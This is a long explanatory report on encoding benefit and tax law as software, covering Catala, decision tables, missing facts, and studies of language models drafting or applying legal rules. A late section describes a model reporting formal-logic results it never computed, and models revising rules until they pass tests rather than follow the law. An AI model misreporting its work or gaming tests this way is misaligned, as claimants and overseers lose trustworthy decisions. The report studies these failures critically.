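Without such a record, the choice is hidden in the code. *Rules, Computation and Politics* looked for these choices in French housing benefit. The researchers couldn't see the official program's source code, so they rebuilt the calculation from the law and interviewed the officials who write that law. They identified three kinds of small choices that developers make unnoticed, which they call imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

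The usual division of labour encourages this. According to Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers in French agencies write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers build from it, often without ever looking at the statute. Programmers told the researchers that the specification was often ambiguous, and that they spent hours on the phone with the lawyers as a result. The researchers prefer to have a lawyer and a programmer work at the same screen. Encoding housing benefit this way took 50 hours of joint work and 120 hours of legal research and other tasks. Counting both people's time in the joint sessions, the total was 220 hours, or about two hours per page of law.

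### What nested conditions hide

A programmer using an ordinary language might encode rules 1, 5 and 6 like this, leaving aside fuel receipts and deadlines:

```
if at_least_70 and on_pension:
    if in_care_home:
        if pays_for_heating:
            pay(600)
        else:
            refuse()
    else:
        pay(600)
else:
    refuse()
```

This gives the right answer in every case, but a lawyer can't check it one rule at a time. No single line corresponds to rule 5. The two refusals look identical, although one follows from rule 1 and the other from rule 5. If lawmakers repeal rule 6, a programmer has to work out which branch to remove.

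Checking code against the law is easy when the code is ten lines long, but France's family benefits agency has 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, by Merigoux's count. The published code for French income tax contains expressions more than ten lines long, built from names such as FLAG_TRTARDIF_R. *Catala* (2022), a paper in the bulletin of the French computing society, says of one such expression that only the person who wrote it could know which article of law it represents.

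Programmers can make code in the same languages easier to check against the law by giving each provision its own small function, with the rule number in its name. But the languages don't enforce this, and a hurried programmer can still add an "if" somewhere else.

### Decision tables, logic programs and OpenFisca

A decision table is the easiest form for a lawyer to read. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), an industry standard, defines how such tables work, so that different software will execute them in the same way. The three rules fit into four rows:

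| Meets rule 1 | In a care home | Pays for heating | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Refuse | Rule 1 |
| Yes | No | Any | Pay | Rule 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Rule 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay | Rule 6 |

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. The first row covers four of them, the second covers two, and the others cover one each. Using this method, a computer can check that a table has no gaps or overlaps, which is hard to do by eye in nested code.

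Tables become unwieldy as exceptions accumulate, because ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. DMN also lets the author choose what happens when several rows match. The "unique" setting treats an overlap as an error. The "first" setting applies the first matching row from the top, so moving a row can change who gets paid even though every row still looks correct.

Logic programs, such as the 1986 encoding of the British Nationality Act, are easy to compare with the statute because each provision can have its own rule. But they tend to obscure the meaning of "not", since most of them treat "not in a care home" as true when the file contains no information.

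OpenFisca is open-source software, first developed in France, for calculating taxes and benefits. For each quantity, the programmer declares whether it belongs to a person or a household, what period it covers, and how to calculate it. The entry can also cite the law and hold several dated versions of the formula. Because the code states whether a quantity belongs to a person or a household, a reviewer would have a good chance of spotting the error in American Medicaid renewals, where states tested households when they should have tested individuals. Exceptions to the rules are harder to review because they are written inside ordinary Python formulas, which often calculate results for thousands of people at once.

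OpenFisca also fills a missing input with a default value, usually zero or "false". This may be acceptable in a simulator that gives people a rough estimate, such as Mes Aides, which France launched in 2014 using OpenFisca to help people find benefits they weren't claiming. But in a system that makes decisions, a default of zero would treat someone whose income is unknown as having no income.

### Ranked exceptions in Catala

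Catala is a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with lawyers for tax and benefits law. The programmer copies a provision into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath, so the two can be read side by side. Catala's logic follows the way statutes state a general rule first and qualify it later. In simplified notation, the heating grant becomes:

```
Rule 1:  entitled = at_least_70 and on_pension and not excluded
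Rule 5:  excluded = true    if in_care_home
Rule 6:  excluded = false   if pays_for_heating   (exception to rule 5)
```

Each rule now has one line. If lawmakers repeal rule 6, the programmer deletes the last line and nothing else changes.

The underlying theory is default logic, which deals with conclusions that hold unless something defeats them. To find the value of "excluded", Catala first evaluates the exceptions to a rule:

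- If exactly one exception applies, its value is the result.
- If two or more apply and nothing ranks one above the other, the program stops with an error.
- If none applies and the rule's own condition is true, the rule supplies the value.
- If none applies and the condition is false, the rule supplies no value. For a yes-or-no condition like "excluded", the answer is then "false".

If a 74-year-old pensioner lives in a care home and the fee includes heating, rule 6 doesn't apply, so rule 5 excludes the pensioner. If the pensioner pays for heating separately, rule 6 overrides rule 5 and the agency pays $600.

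The order of evaluation can cause an error that is easy to miss. A programmer could write rule 6 as "entitled = true if pays_for_heating" and rank it above rule 5, which ranks above rule 1. Every line would seem to match its provision. But an exception that applies replaces the rule beneath it, including its conditions, so a 30-year-old with a heating bill would wrongly get the grant. Rule 6 only switches off rule 5, and the code has to do the same.

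The error for conflicting exceptions can reveal mistakes in the code or the law. Suppose lawmakers later raise the grant to $900 for veterans and to $750 for people in remote areas, but forget to say what veterans in remote areas should get. With a chain of "if" statements, these veterans would get whichever amount the programmer wrote first. Catala instead stops with an error. Merigoux and colleagues explain that such a conflict means "either programmer error, or a fatal flaw in the law". For this to be safe, the surrounding system has to catch the error and send the case to an official, who can pay the undisputed $750 in the meantime.

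Encoding French family benefits in Catala exposed a bug in the official implementation, and encoding housing benefit exposed the mistakes in the executive order. The researchers also proved mathematically that the central step in translating Catala into an ordinary language preserves its meaning. The proof covers a simplified version of Catala, which they compared by eye with the roughly 100 lines of the real compiler that perform this step. The proof also can't show that the people encoding a statute read it correctly.

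Most of this is still research. OCaml's *package catala*, the language's page in a software directory, describes Catala as a research project of Inria, the French computing institute, and warns that the compiler is "yet unstable". The housing benefit program was a reconstruction made outside the agency that pays the benefit. For income tax, the French tax authority took the smaller step of starting to move its existing code to a modern compiler. This preserves decades of work but also the unreadable expressions. An agency that isn't ready to depend on Catala can still copy its main ideas by keeping each provision next to its code and ranking exceptions explicitly.

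### When a fact is missing

None of these rules helps if the program treats a missing fact as a "no". To avoid that, every condition needs three possible values: true, false and unknown. The logic is simple:

- "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown.
- "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.
- "Not A" is unknown if A is unknown.

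In the heating grant, a person is excluded if they are in a care home and do not pay for their own heating. Here is how the two approaches treat incomplete files:

| Meets rule 1 | In a care home | Pays for heating | If missing means "no" | If missing means "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Missing | Refuse | Unknown: ask about heating |
| Yes | Missing | No | Pay | Unknown: ask about the home |
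| Yes | No | Missing | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | Missing | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| No | Yes | Missing | Refuse | Refuse |

Treating missing facts as "no" can produce a wrongful refusal, as in the first row, or a wrongful payment, as in the second. Three-valued logic prevents both errors and still gives a definite answer in the last three cases, where the missing fact can't change the answer. When the answer is unknown, the system should move to the safe state the agency chose in advance, such as holding a new claim while it asks one question.

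The same method handles judgements that only a person may make. Whether a late claimant had a "reasonable excuse" stays unknown until an official enters an answer. Simple and complex cases can therefore go through the same program, with some pausing for an official. This helps address a concern in the Catala handbook that automating only the simple cases and handling the others separately widens the digital divide.

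Existing tools only partly support the safe handling of missing facts. DMN's expression language has a value for missing data and uses three-valued logic, but a final "anything else: refuse" row in a decision table will still refuse every case with a missing fact. Catala stops if it needs a missing input, which is safer than guessing. But it evaluates exceptions first, so a missing heating record could stop the case of someone who lives at home, even though the record doesn't matter for them.

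Three-valued logic sometimes returns "unknown" when the answer can be determined. Suppose one rule pays $600 to people who live alone and another pays $600 to people who live with others. If the file doesn't show which applies, both rules return "unknown", although the person gets $600 either way. The program can solve this by trying every possible value of the missing fact and checking whether the result changes. With ten missing yes-or-no facts, that means 1,024 calculations. The compiled version of French family benefits took half a millisecond per household, so 1,024 calculations would take about half a second. Missing amounts, such as an unknown income, are harder because they have too many possible values to try, so the program has to work with ranges.

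The file should also record why a fact is missing, because the next step depends on whether nobody asked, somebody asked and got no reply, or two databases disagree. Michigan's system made a finding of fraud when people did not reply. Software should treat a missing reply as a "no" only where the law allows it.

### Links between the law and the code

Traceability means that someone can find the code that carries out any provision and the provision behind any piece of code. If programmers tag every rule with the provision and its version, a computer can produce two lists before each release.

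One list shows code that has no matching provision. It would have included Colorado's rule denying Medicaid to cancer patients, since no law contained that limit. A forgotten exception would appear on the other list, which shows provisions that have no code. Rules 3 and 4 of the heating grant also need entries, even though officials apply them, because the software still has to prompt for the excuse and offer the extra money. Without these entries, nobody could tell a provision left to officials from one that the team forgot.

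The links can also improve decision letters. Catala's interpreter can show which part of the statute each step came from. An agency refusing a care home resident could then tell them that rule 5 excluded them because they had answered that they don't pay for heating, and that rule 6 would apply if they do pay. The resident would know what to dispute.

But a link between a provision and its code records only that someone believed the code carried out the provision. A small study by Merigoux and colleagues suggests that such beliefs can be unreliable. They reversed a comparison in the Catala code for part of section 121, so that "at most" became "at least", and gave the code and the legal text to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of those seven had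 spotted the error.

The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students were also reading unfamiliar American law. Still, five people were ready to certify code that contained a reversed comparison. A lawyer's signature on a side-by-side document is therefore weak evidence that the code matches the law, unless the lawyer has also seen what the code does with sample cases. Some tools help with this, such as the one presented in *CUTECat* (2024), which generates test cases from Catala programs.

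### Drafting the law and the code together

So far, the team has received a finished statute and has had to accept its gaps. Under one form of rules as code, programmers work with the drafters while the law is still a bill. A programmer who tries to encode rule 5 as soon as it is drafted will immediately ask which date applies. The drafter can then add "on 1 June", and nobody will need the entry in the interpretation record. New Zealand tried this in 2018 with a team of policy staff, drafters and programmers.

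Writing rules so that code can be checked against them carries two risks. Lawmakers sometimes leave a phrase vague because they could not agree on anything more precise, and a programmer who asks for a precise meaning is reopening a political compromise. The process may also favour rules that are easy to compute. "Reasonable excuse" could become "a hospital stay of at least three days", which a computer can easily check but which excludes someone whose house flooded. Drafters can reduce this second risk by writing down the policy intent first, then checking whether each change serves that intent or only makes the code simpler.

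In July 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a consultation on a more ambitious idea that it calls Law as Code. At present, each agency and software company encodes the same law separately. Under the proposal, the state would publish an authorised, executable version that all of them could use. This version would include conditions, exceptions, time limits and discretionary powers, and would link to the legal text.

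The proposal has two safeguards: the text would remain legally binding, and discretionary and evaluative parts would stay visible "rather than being silently converted into deterministic rules". For the heating grant, the official version would contain the age test as code and mark the extra $400 as a choice for an official.

A shared version could remove a lot of duplication. According to Merigoux, the French tax authority alone has three programs for income tax, written in three languages and totalling about 180,000 lines. Any change in the law means updating all three, and they can become inconsistent. Catala is also designed to avoid this duplication, since a single program can be converted into code for mass calculations, online simulators and economic models.

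### Would an official version harden one reading?

The OECD says that Law as Code would eliminate the gap between legal text and practical application without affecting how anyone interprets the law. These claims seem to conflict. Rule 5 has no date, so a program that applies it must either contain a date that lawmakers never chose or leave the gap open.

Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that all encoding involves such choices. At Queensland University of Technology, they worked with a software company to encode a 2019 Australian law that requires financial firms to define the target market for their products. There was clear demand for an automated version, but the law mixed precise rules with discretionary ones and was difficult to encode. They cite an earlier study's finding that a two-sentence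 provision can have 48 readings, and they note that legally trained coders can encode the same text differently.

They also criticise the habit of coding the "plain meaning" of a text without considering alternatives. They describe three mindsets, which rule 5 can illustrate. A technocratic coder looks for a technical solution and might pick 1 June because the database already records where people live on that date. A coherentist coder wants the law to be consistent and might pick the same date because rule 1 uses it. A regulatory-instrumental coder asks what the grant is for and might look at the whole season, because someone who moves into a home on 3 June will have almost no heating bills that winter.

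Legal translators have long argued over what a translation should be faithful to, and scholars have adapted their answers to code. A coder can be faithful to the text, to the legal instrument or to the function of the program. A coder who is faithful to the text turns "reasonable excuse" into a yes-or-no question and leaves the user to answer it. One who is faithful to the instrument asks the same question, but marks it as a legal judgement and adds notes on what the phrase means in context. One who is faithful to the program's function might replace the question with a list of factors from past cases, weighted to suit whoever commissioned the program.

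The last approach can make sense for a company that wants to stay well within the law, because the company bears the burden of its own caution, whereas in a benefits agency that burden would fall on the claimant. Fidelity to the instrument is the better standard for an agency, because it means interpreting the provision with everything a court would use, while leaving the judgement to someone authorised to make it.

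Critics of official code worry that it could give one interpretation the force of law. If the authorised version uses 1 June, every agency, adviser and website will use it too. A claimant who thinks the date is wrong can still go to court, because the text of the law is binding, but will have to argue against a state-approved program that thousands of earlier decisions have followed. Few people will do that over $600, so in practice whoever wrote the code may have decided a question that belongs to the courts.

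Agencies' private programs already apply a single interpretation of the law to everyone, and outsiders can't see it. Publishing the code at least shows people which interpretation the agency chose, so they can challenge it. This is a good argument against keeping the code secret, but it doesn't do much to address the concern about uniformity. When three agencies encode a provision separately, their disagreement may reveal that it is ambiguous, and that warning is lost if all three use the same official code.

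It therefore matters a great deal whether the official version includes the interpretation record and keeps the rejected readings. Software testing can expose an ambiguity, but only someone with legal authority can resolve it, although COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, lists resolving ambiguities through testing among the benefits claimed for Catala. Until an ambiguity is resolved, software can treat the disputed reading like a missing fact and calculate the result both ways. Under rule 5, the two dates give different answers only for people who moved into a care home between 2 June and 31 August and don't pay for their own heating. The agency can refer this small group to an official and settle everyone else's claim automatically.

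A computer would need only a fraction of a second to apply even 48 readings to a claim. Noticing that those readings exist is harder. If an agency publishes its code and its interpretation record, claimants' lawyers can look for any it missed.

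## Using language models to write or apply the rules

Encoding French housing benefit by hand took about two hours of skilled work per page of law. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can draft code for a page in minutes. It can also read a statute and a claimant's file and propose a decision without anyone writing code. An agency can make its system fail safe much more easily if it uses models only to draft the code.

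### Writing the code once or deciding every case

When a model drafts the code, people check the draft against the law, and the agency then runs the same code on every claim. The model has no part in individual decisions. Alternatively, the agency can give the model the law and the facts of each case and ask it for an answer.

| | Model drafts code, fixed code decides | Model decides each case |
|---|---|---|
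| Repeatability | The same facts give the same result until someone changes the code | The result can change between runs, with the wording of the request, or when the supplier updates the model |
| Reasons | The program can list the rules it applied | The model writes an explanation, which may not describe how it reached the answer |
| Traceability | Each line can link to a provision | No line corresponds to a provision |
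| Size of an error | A wrong line affects everyone it covers | An error may affect scattered cases or everyone with similar facts |

Suppliers also withdraw models. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested several models in March 2026. When they went back to them in April, OpenAI had retired GPT-5.3, so nobody could rerun it. An agency that had used GPT-5.3 to refuse claims in March could not have reproduced those decisions for an appeal in April.

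The explanations are a problem because they look like a lawyer's reasons. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from confidentiality agreements and asked whether each clause established a statement, contradicted it or left it open. One version of the test required the model to translate the clause into formal logic and report the result from a solver, a program that checks logical formulas. All five models sometimes reported a result that contradicted the solver's, without having run the logic. A benefits letter produced this way could present a proof that was never run, and the claimant could waste an appeal arguing against it.

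An agency can also use fixed code to apply the rules and a model only to find facts in documents, such as the amount on a fuel receipt. The model may still misread the receipt, but its reading appears in the file as an ordinary entry, which the claimant or an official can correct.

### How well models write the code

Two Georgetown University groups, the Digital Benefits Network and the Massive Data Institute, tried this with American benefits between June 2024 and February 2025. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments with SNAP and Medicaid rules in seven states. In one, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to fill in a template of eligibility rules. Without the official policy documents, GPT-4o got none of the income and asset limits right, but it correctly filled in all the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less from state to state.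 Supplying the documents fixed much of the problem with the limits.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write eligibility code. A short request produced unusable code, while a long request with detailed instructions produced code that ran and was partly correct. They also tried a chain of requests, in which GPT-4o summarised the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the logic and turned the outline into code, but this code didn't run. The researchers warn that errors can arise at each step of such a chain. The same can happen when a rule passes from policy staff to analysts to programmers.

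A stricter format helps. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, used GPT-4o to translate American state laws on data breaches into Python. They defined the kinds of object the code could contain, such as a rule, a condition or an exemption, and gave GPT-4o three similar paragraphs with their translations as examples. They then compared its output for 182 new paragraphs, item by item, with translations Singhal had written by hand. Nearly all the code ran, but on the first attempt only 40 percent of the paragraphs were correct in every item. With three attempts, 62 percent of the paragraphs had at least one fully correct version, but this is useful only if someone can identify the correct version.

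The comparison was strict, because copying slightly different words from the statute could count as an error. It also didn't test whether the rules led to the right decisions. The pattern of errors is more worrying than the total. GPT-4o identified nearly all the defined terms but fewer than four in ten of the exemptions, and a reviewer can easily overlook a missing exemption. Fewer than four in ten of the exemptions it reported were right.

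Machine translation also saves less time than it appears to. Singhal needed about five minutes per paragraph to write and check a translation by hand, and checking a machine's translation properly may take nearly as long.

Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, could test actual decisions because the Netherlands publishes the DMN decision tables behind its planning portal, which tells people whether they need a permit. Graus had GPT-5.1, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, generate new versions of 95 of these decision models from the text of the law. For 58 of them, Graus ran the official and generated versions on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in total. On average, the two versions agreed 51 to 53 percent of the time, even though GPT-5.1 had received the correct list of inputs and possible outcomes. Agreement was about 60 percent for the models that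 answer only yes or no, where random guessing would give 50 percent.

These figures probably understate how often the generated versions would be right in practice, because rare combinations counted as much as common ones and many of the official models contained a placeholder that could not be derived from the law. Still, the results varied a lot between attempts. For a third of the models, the best of five attempts matched the official version completely, but an agency encoding a new law has no official version with which to identify the best attempt.

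One generated model, for wind turbine noise, had almost the same structure as the official one but agreed with it on only 30 percent of the combinations. Another, for alarm systems, looked quite different from the official model because GPT-5.1 had left out steps that had no effect, but it agreed on every combination. Comparing the diagrams would therefore have led a reviewer to approve the wrong model.

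### Where the models lost track of an exception

Simpson and colleagues tested the other use, in which the model decides each case. Among their tests was an invented law on who may crew a spacecraft:

- An applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Applicants with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt.

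An applicant therefore passes in any of three ways: having 500 hours and a licence, being 60 or over on a non-orbital mission, or having 1,000 hours. Someone aged 59 with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first test for lack of a licence and the second because of age, but passes the third and is eligible. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both refused this applicant every time.

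| Applicant, eligible in each case | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 years old, 1,000 hours, no licence | 0 of 3 correct | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 25 years old, 1,500 hours, no licence, not orbital | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 60 years old, 999 hours, licence, orbital | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simpson and colleagues think most of the models treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age. That fits the first two applicants but doesn't explain the third, who has a licence and more than 500 hours and so needs no exemption.

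Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. When the seven it got wrong were rerun ten more times each, it gave the wrong answer all 70 times. An agency therefore can't count on a model's errors being random. Everyone with the same facts may get the same wrong refusal, as they would from a faulty line of code, but there would be no line to find and correct.

The researchers tried to fix this by telling Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, but its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, while approvals of ineligible applicants rose from zero to 20.

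In April the researchers repeated the original test with the same request and model names. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Anthropic had announced no new version of either. The change in Opus was an improvement, but an agency using it would have refused someone in March and approved an identical applicant in April under the same law.

All three authors work for Aethis, which sells the alternative, an engine that runs fixed rules drafted with a language model's help. The engine scored 100 percent on these tests, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the tests took the engine's own rules as the correct answers. In a better comparison, using 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, a model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. This combination got 94.8 percent right, compared with 91.8 percent for Sonnet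 4.6 alone and 92.6 percent for the newer Opus 4.7. The gap was largest on tasks that combine several conditions. Most of the combination's errors came on tasks where the engine did little beyond passing on the model's reading of a single clause.

Aethis was running a pilot in UK immigration work in 2026. Its system prepares eligibility assessments, which solicitors review before making the decisions. This is a cautious start, and because the solicitors act for applicants, it is quite different from a government office using a model to refuse them.

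### Dividing the work in tax cases

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three ways of using language models to calculate tax on the same cases. The models worked out the tax directly, wrote a logic program containing both the rules and the taxpayer's facts, or encoded only the facts for use with rules that people had already encoded. The cases covered 100 invented taxpayers and nine sections of the US tax code. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the tax owed to the nearest dollar, and a case counted as unanswered if the program failed to run.

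| Who does what | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 works out the tax directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 encodes the rules and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People encode the rules, GPT-5 encodes the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The last arrangement was the most accurate, though GPT-5 also had the advantage of seeing five similar cases that people had already encoded. The arrangement still produced nine errors, so a correct encoding of the law doesn't protect a taxpayer if the model gets their facts wrong.

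The researchers also estimated what the errors would cost. They counted $270 for each unanswered case, roughly what an American spends on filing a return, as well as any overpaid tax and a 20 percent penalty on large underpayments. With OpenAI's o3, the average cost per case was $6,432 when the model answered directly and $47 when it wrote a program to calculate the answer. o3 made 44 errors answering directly and 15 writing programs, which is too small a difference to explain a more than hundredfold gap in cost, so a few of the direct answers must have been wrong by enormous amounts.

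### Results from newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and the newer ones are better at some of this work. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in October on 240 tasks. For each task, a model received a folder of files and the original rules, and had to find the rules that applied and work out the answer. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average score, 55 percent, compared with 45 percent for GPT-5.5. On the 48 tax tasks it scored 86 percent, compared with 62 for GPT-5.5, but on procurement it scored only 27. The best models available may do better, because *RuleTrek* tested no Claude models and used GPT-6-Astra to build the tasks without testing it.

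Tax rules may be unusually easy for language models because they are mostly arithmetic and fixed tests. A high score on them is encouraging mainly for the parts of a benefits statute that software could decide without a language model.

Newer models also have trouble when an earlier version of the law applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) reports that nine model configurations all got more than 70 percent of cases right under the new law and fewer than 25 percent under the old. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse under the old law. More computation didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol got 41 percent of the old-law cases right at its lowest effort setting and 33 percent at its highest.

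If a language model applied the current rules to a late heating grant claim for the winter of 2026, it would refuse a care home resident who is entitled to $600 under the old rules. An agency can avoid this by having ordinary code select the version of the rules that applies to the claim and giving the model only that version.

### Would better models solve the problem?

In Jurayj and colleagues' tests, when models had to encode both rules and facts, the smaller reasoning models solved one or two of the 100 tax cases, while o3 solved 75. They suggest that if that trend continues, "entire legal systems could be distilled into programmatic logic". Graus expects a more modest gain. Lawyers would specify the information a decision requires and its possible outcomes, a model would draft the logic, and people would verify it. The agency would then depend less on the few people who understand both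 the law and decision tables.

Others worry that better models will make the remaining errors harder to find. The wind turbine model is one example of an error that looked right. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another, from a January 2024 test in which ChatGPT translated four legal statements into formal logic. The author noticed three of its failures only when preparing the paper. The test was very small and used an old model, but the author was an expert who was looking for errors.

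A better model may leave almost as many errors in the running system if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a benefit has 1,000 rules. If a model gets 5 percent of them wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 10 wrong rules reach the public. If a better model gets only 1 percent wrong, but its code reads so well that reviewers catch only 20 percent of the errors, 8 wrong rules reach the public. If reviewers still caught 80 percent, only 2 would. None of these experiments measured how the reviewers' catch rate changes as models improve, so neither side can settle the argument yet.

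Better models are unlikely to remove errors that come from unclear rules rather than from translating the rules into code. Rule 5 of the heating grant has no date, so any model has to choose one, and a strong model will probably choose sensibly and write clean code around it. The tax experiment couldn't show this problem because its designers had edited the statutes to make them unambiguous. An agency should therefore have the model list every open point for the interpretation record before it writes any code. The model may well find readings that a tired lawyer would miss.

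### When the system should hold back

Fail-safe design still applies when a language model is involved, but the agency has to decide what will put a case into its safe state. The simplest trigger is a missing fact or a gap in the law, but models tend to fill gaps. In the contract tests, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked directly, treated an open question as settled in favour of the statement in 20 percent of all examples. The figure fell to 4 percent when a solver worked from Claude's own translation of the same clauses into formulas. The solver couldn't assume anything that wasn't in the formulas. This is a good reason to let fixed logic determine whether a case is unresolved, even if a model read the text.

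Asking the model how sure it is, and referring a case to an official whenever the answer is below, say, 90 percent, is a weak safeguard. The Georgetown researchers found that when models gave incorrect information about benefits, they often did so in a confident tone, and called for a standard way to measure uncertainty. Simpson and colleagues didn't record stated confidence, but their 70 identical wrong answers show that a model can be consistently wrong, so asking it again and taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped either.

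A model's answers can also depend on things unrelated to the case. On one type of contract clause, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 304 of 308 questions when the request included worked examples, although only about half the correct answers were yes. Removing the examples raised its accuracy on a set of 154 cases from 54 to 93 percent. There is little reason to expect the model's stated probabilities to be more stable than its answers, so the agency should instead estimate the chance of a wrongful refusal from the model's results on cases with known answers.

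Disagreement between two encodings is a better trigger. The agency produces the encodings independently, runs both on each claim and makes no adverse decision when the results differ. Two models can write the encodings, but two people or teams can also do so. For example, *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that encoding French family benefits in Catala exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca.

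The tax experiment shows how much the method depends on the runs making independent errors. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if GPT-5 gave it twice, wrong answers fell from 24 to 9 and 18 cases went unanswered. The runs clearly shared some errors, because if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about 6 cases (0.24 × 0.24 × 100), and they would rarely have given the same wrong amount.

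The same check helped even less when people had encoded the rules. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers from nine to six and doubled the unanswered cases from five to ten. The average cost of errors stayed at $2.28 per case by the researchers' measure, apparently because the check removed only errors that would have cost the taxpayer nothing.

Combining two methods can work better. When GPT-4.1's answers were accepted only if it reached the same figure directly and by encoding the facts, it gave 47 correct answers and no wrong ones, leaving 53 cases for a person. The true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, with the absence of wrong answers due to chance. The combination did not help GPT-5, which got about 7 percent of its accepted answers wrong either way.

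An agency can make its two encodings more independent by using models from different suppliers, or a model and a human team, and by having both work from the statute. Encodings made from the same business rules will share every error in those rules. The two teams need to agree in advance on the list of inputs and outcomes, or their results won't be comparable. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* cites a study in which legally trained people who encoded Australia's Copyright Act produced different encodings unless they had first agreed on key terms. But agreeing on what "lives in a care home" means would go too far, because it would hide the phrase's ambiguity.

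Comparing answers also catches fewer errors when the decision is yes-or-no, because two programs that are both wrong about a case always give the same answer. The comparison should therefore include intermediate results. If one program refuses a resident under rule 5 and the other refuses because of a missed deadline, at least one of them probably contains a mistake, even though their answers match.

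The last safeguard is to apply one-sided automation to language models, so that only officials can make adverse decisions. This would have worked well for Opus 4.6 in March with the original request, because all seven errors were refusals, which an official would have seen. With the revised request, an official would have seen the four wrongful refusals but not the 20 wrongful approvals. A small change in wording can thus shift a model's errors from refusals to approvals, which no official reviews. After any such change, the agency should have officials check a sample of approvals too.

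### Passing the tests without following the law

In AI research, a specification problem arises when a system meets the objective its designers stated but not the one they intended. Two of the papers on encoding law describe something similar, though none develops the comparison. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 percent when it reported the result of the formal reasoning itself, and 74.5 percent when the solver determined the result. Choosing a method by score would therefore have favored the first, even though the model sometimes skipped the reasoning it reported doing.

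Aethis has a version of this problem when drafting rules. Legal experts write test cases with the correct outcomes, and a model revises the rules until they pass. The model's stated objective is to pass the tests, although the intended one is to follow the law. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their engine will faithfully apply a wrong rule, and leave open whether changes in the drafting model could produce wrong rules that pass the tests by coincidence. If the experts' cases for the heating grant include no care home resident who pays for their own heating, code that omits rule 6 will pass every test. Keeping some cases hidden from the model makes it harder to fit the tests without following the law, but it won't reveal errors in a provision that nobody thought to test.

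## Testing the code against the law before launch

A test compares what the software does with what someone thinks it should do, so it can't expose a misreading that the tester shares. If the analyst who writes the heating agency's business rules overlooks rule 6, a tester who works from those business rules will record "refuse" as the right answer for a care home resident who pays for heating. The test will then pass when the software wrongly refuses that resident.

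In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Jinhyung Bae measured how much a test can overstate a program's accuracy when both rest on the same reading of the law. Bae had language models write rules for deciding whether a Korean company was a small or medium enterprise in a given year, a status that brings tax and other benefits. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its rules matched Bae's own encoding in 98.9 percent of cases but matched the status the companies had reported in only 89.0 percent. The companies may have made mistakes too, but a tester who compared the rules only with Bae's encoding would have seen a mismatch in about one case in 90 instead of one in nine.

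In software engineering, the oracle problem is the lack of a reliable source of right answers to test against. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes working out the correct result for a single taxpayer as slow, expensive and prone to error. Test methods get their right answers from different sources, so an agency needs to use several methods.

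### Cases that a lawyer works out from the statute

A lawyer who had no part in writing the business rules can invent claimants, work out by hand what the statute gives them, and record each answer before anyone runs the software. For the heating grant, with the care home rules in force from 2027, the list might begin like this:

| Claimant (meets all other conditions) | Right answer | What the case tests |
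|---|---|---|
| Turned 70 on 1 June, spent exactly $300, claimed on 30 September | Pay | Three boundaries at once |
| Turned 70 on 2 June | Refuse | Age |
| Lives in a care home and pays for heating | Pay | Rule 6 |
| Lives in a care home, no record of who pays for heating | Ask | A missing fact |
| Claimed on 1 October after a hospital stay | Send to an official | A judgement the software may not make |
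| Lives in a care home, doesn't pay for heating, claims late for the winter of 2026 | Send to an official, then pay if the excuse is reasonable | The older version of the law |

Court decisions can supply more cases, with answers that neither the lawyer nor the programmer chose.

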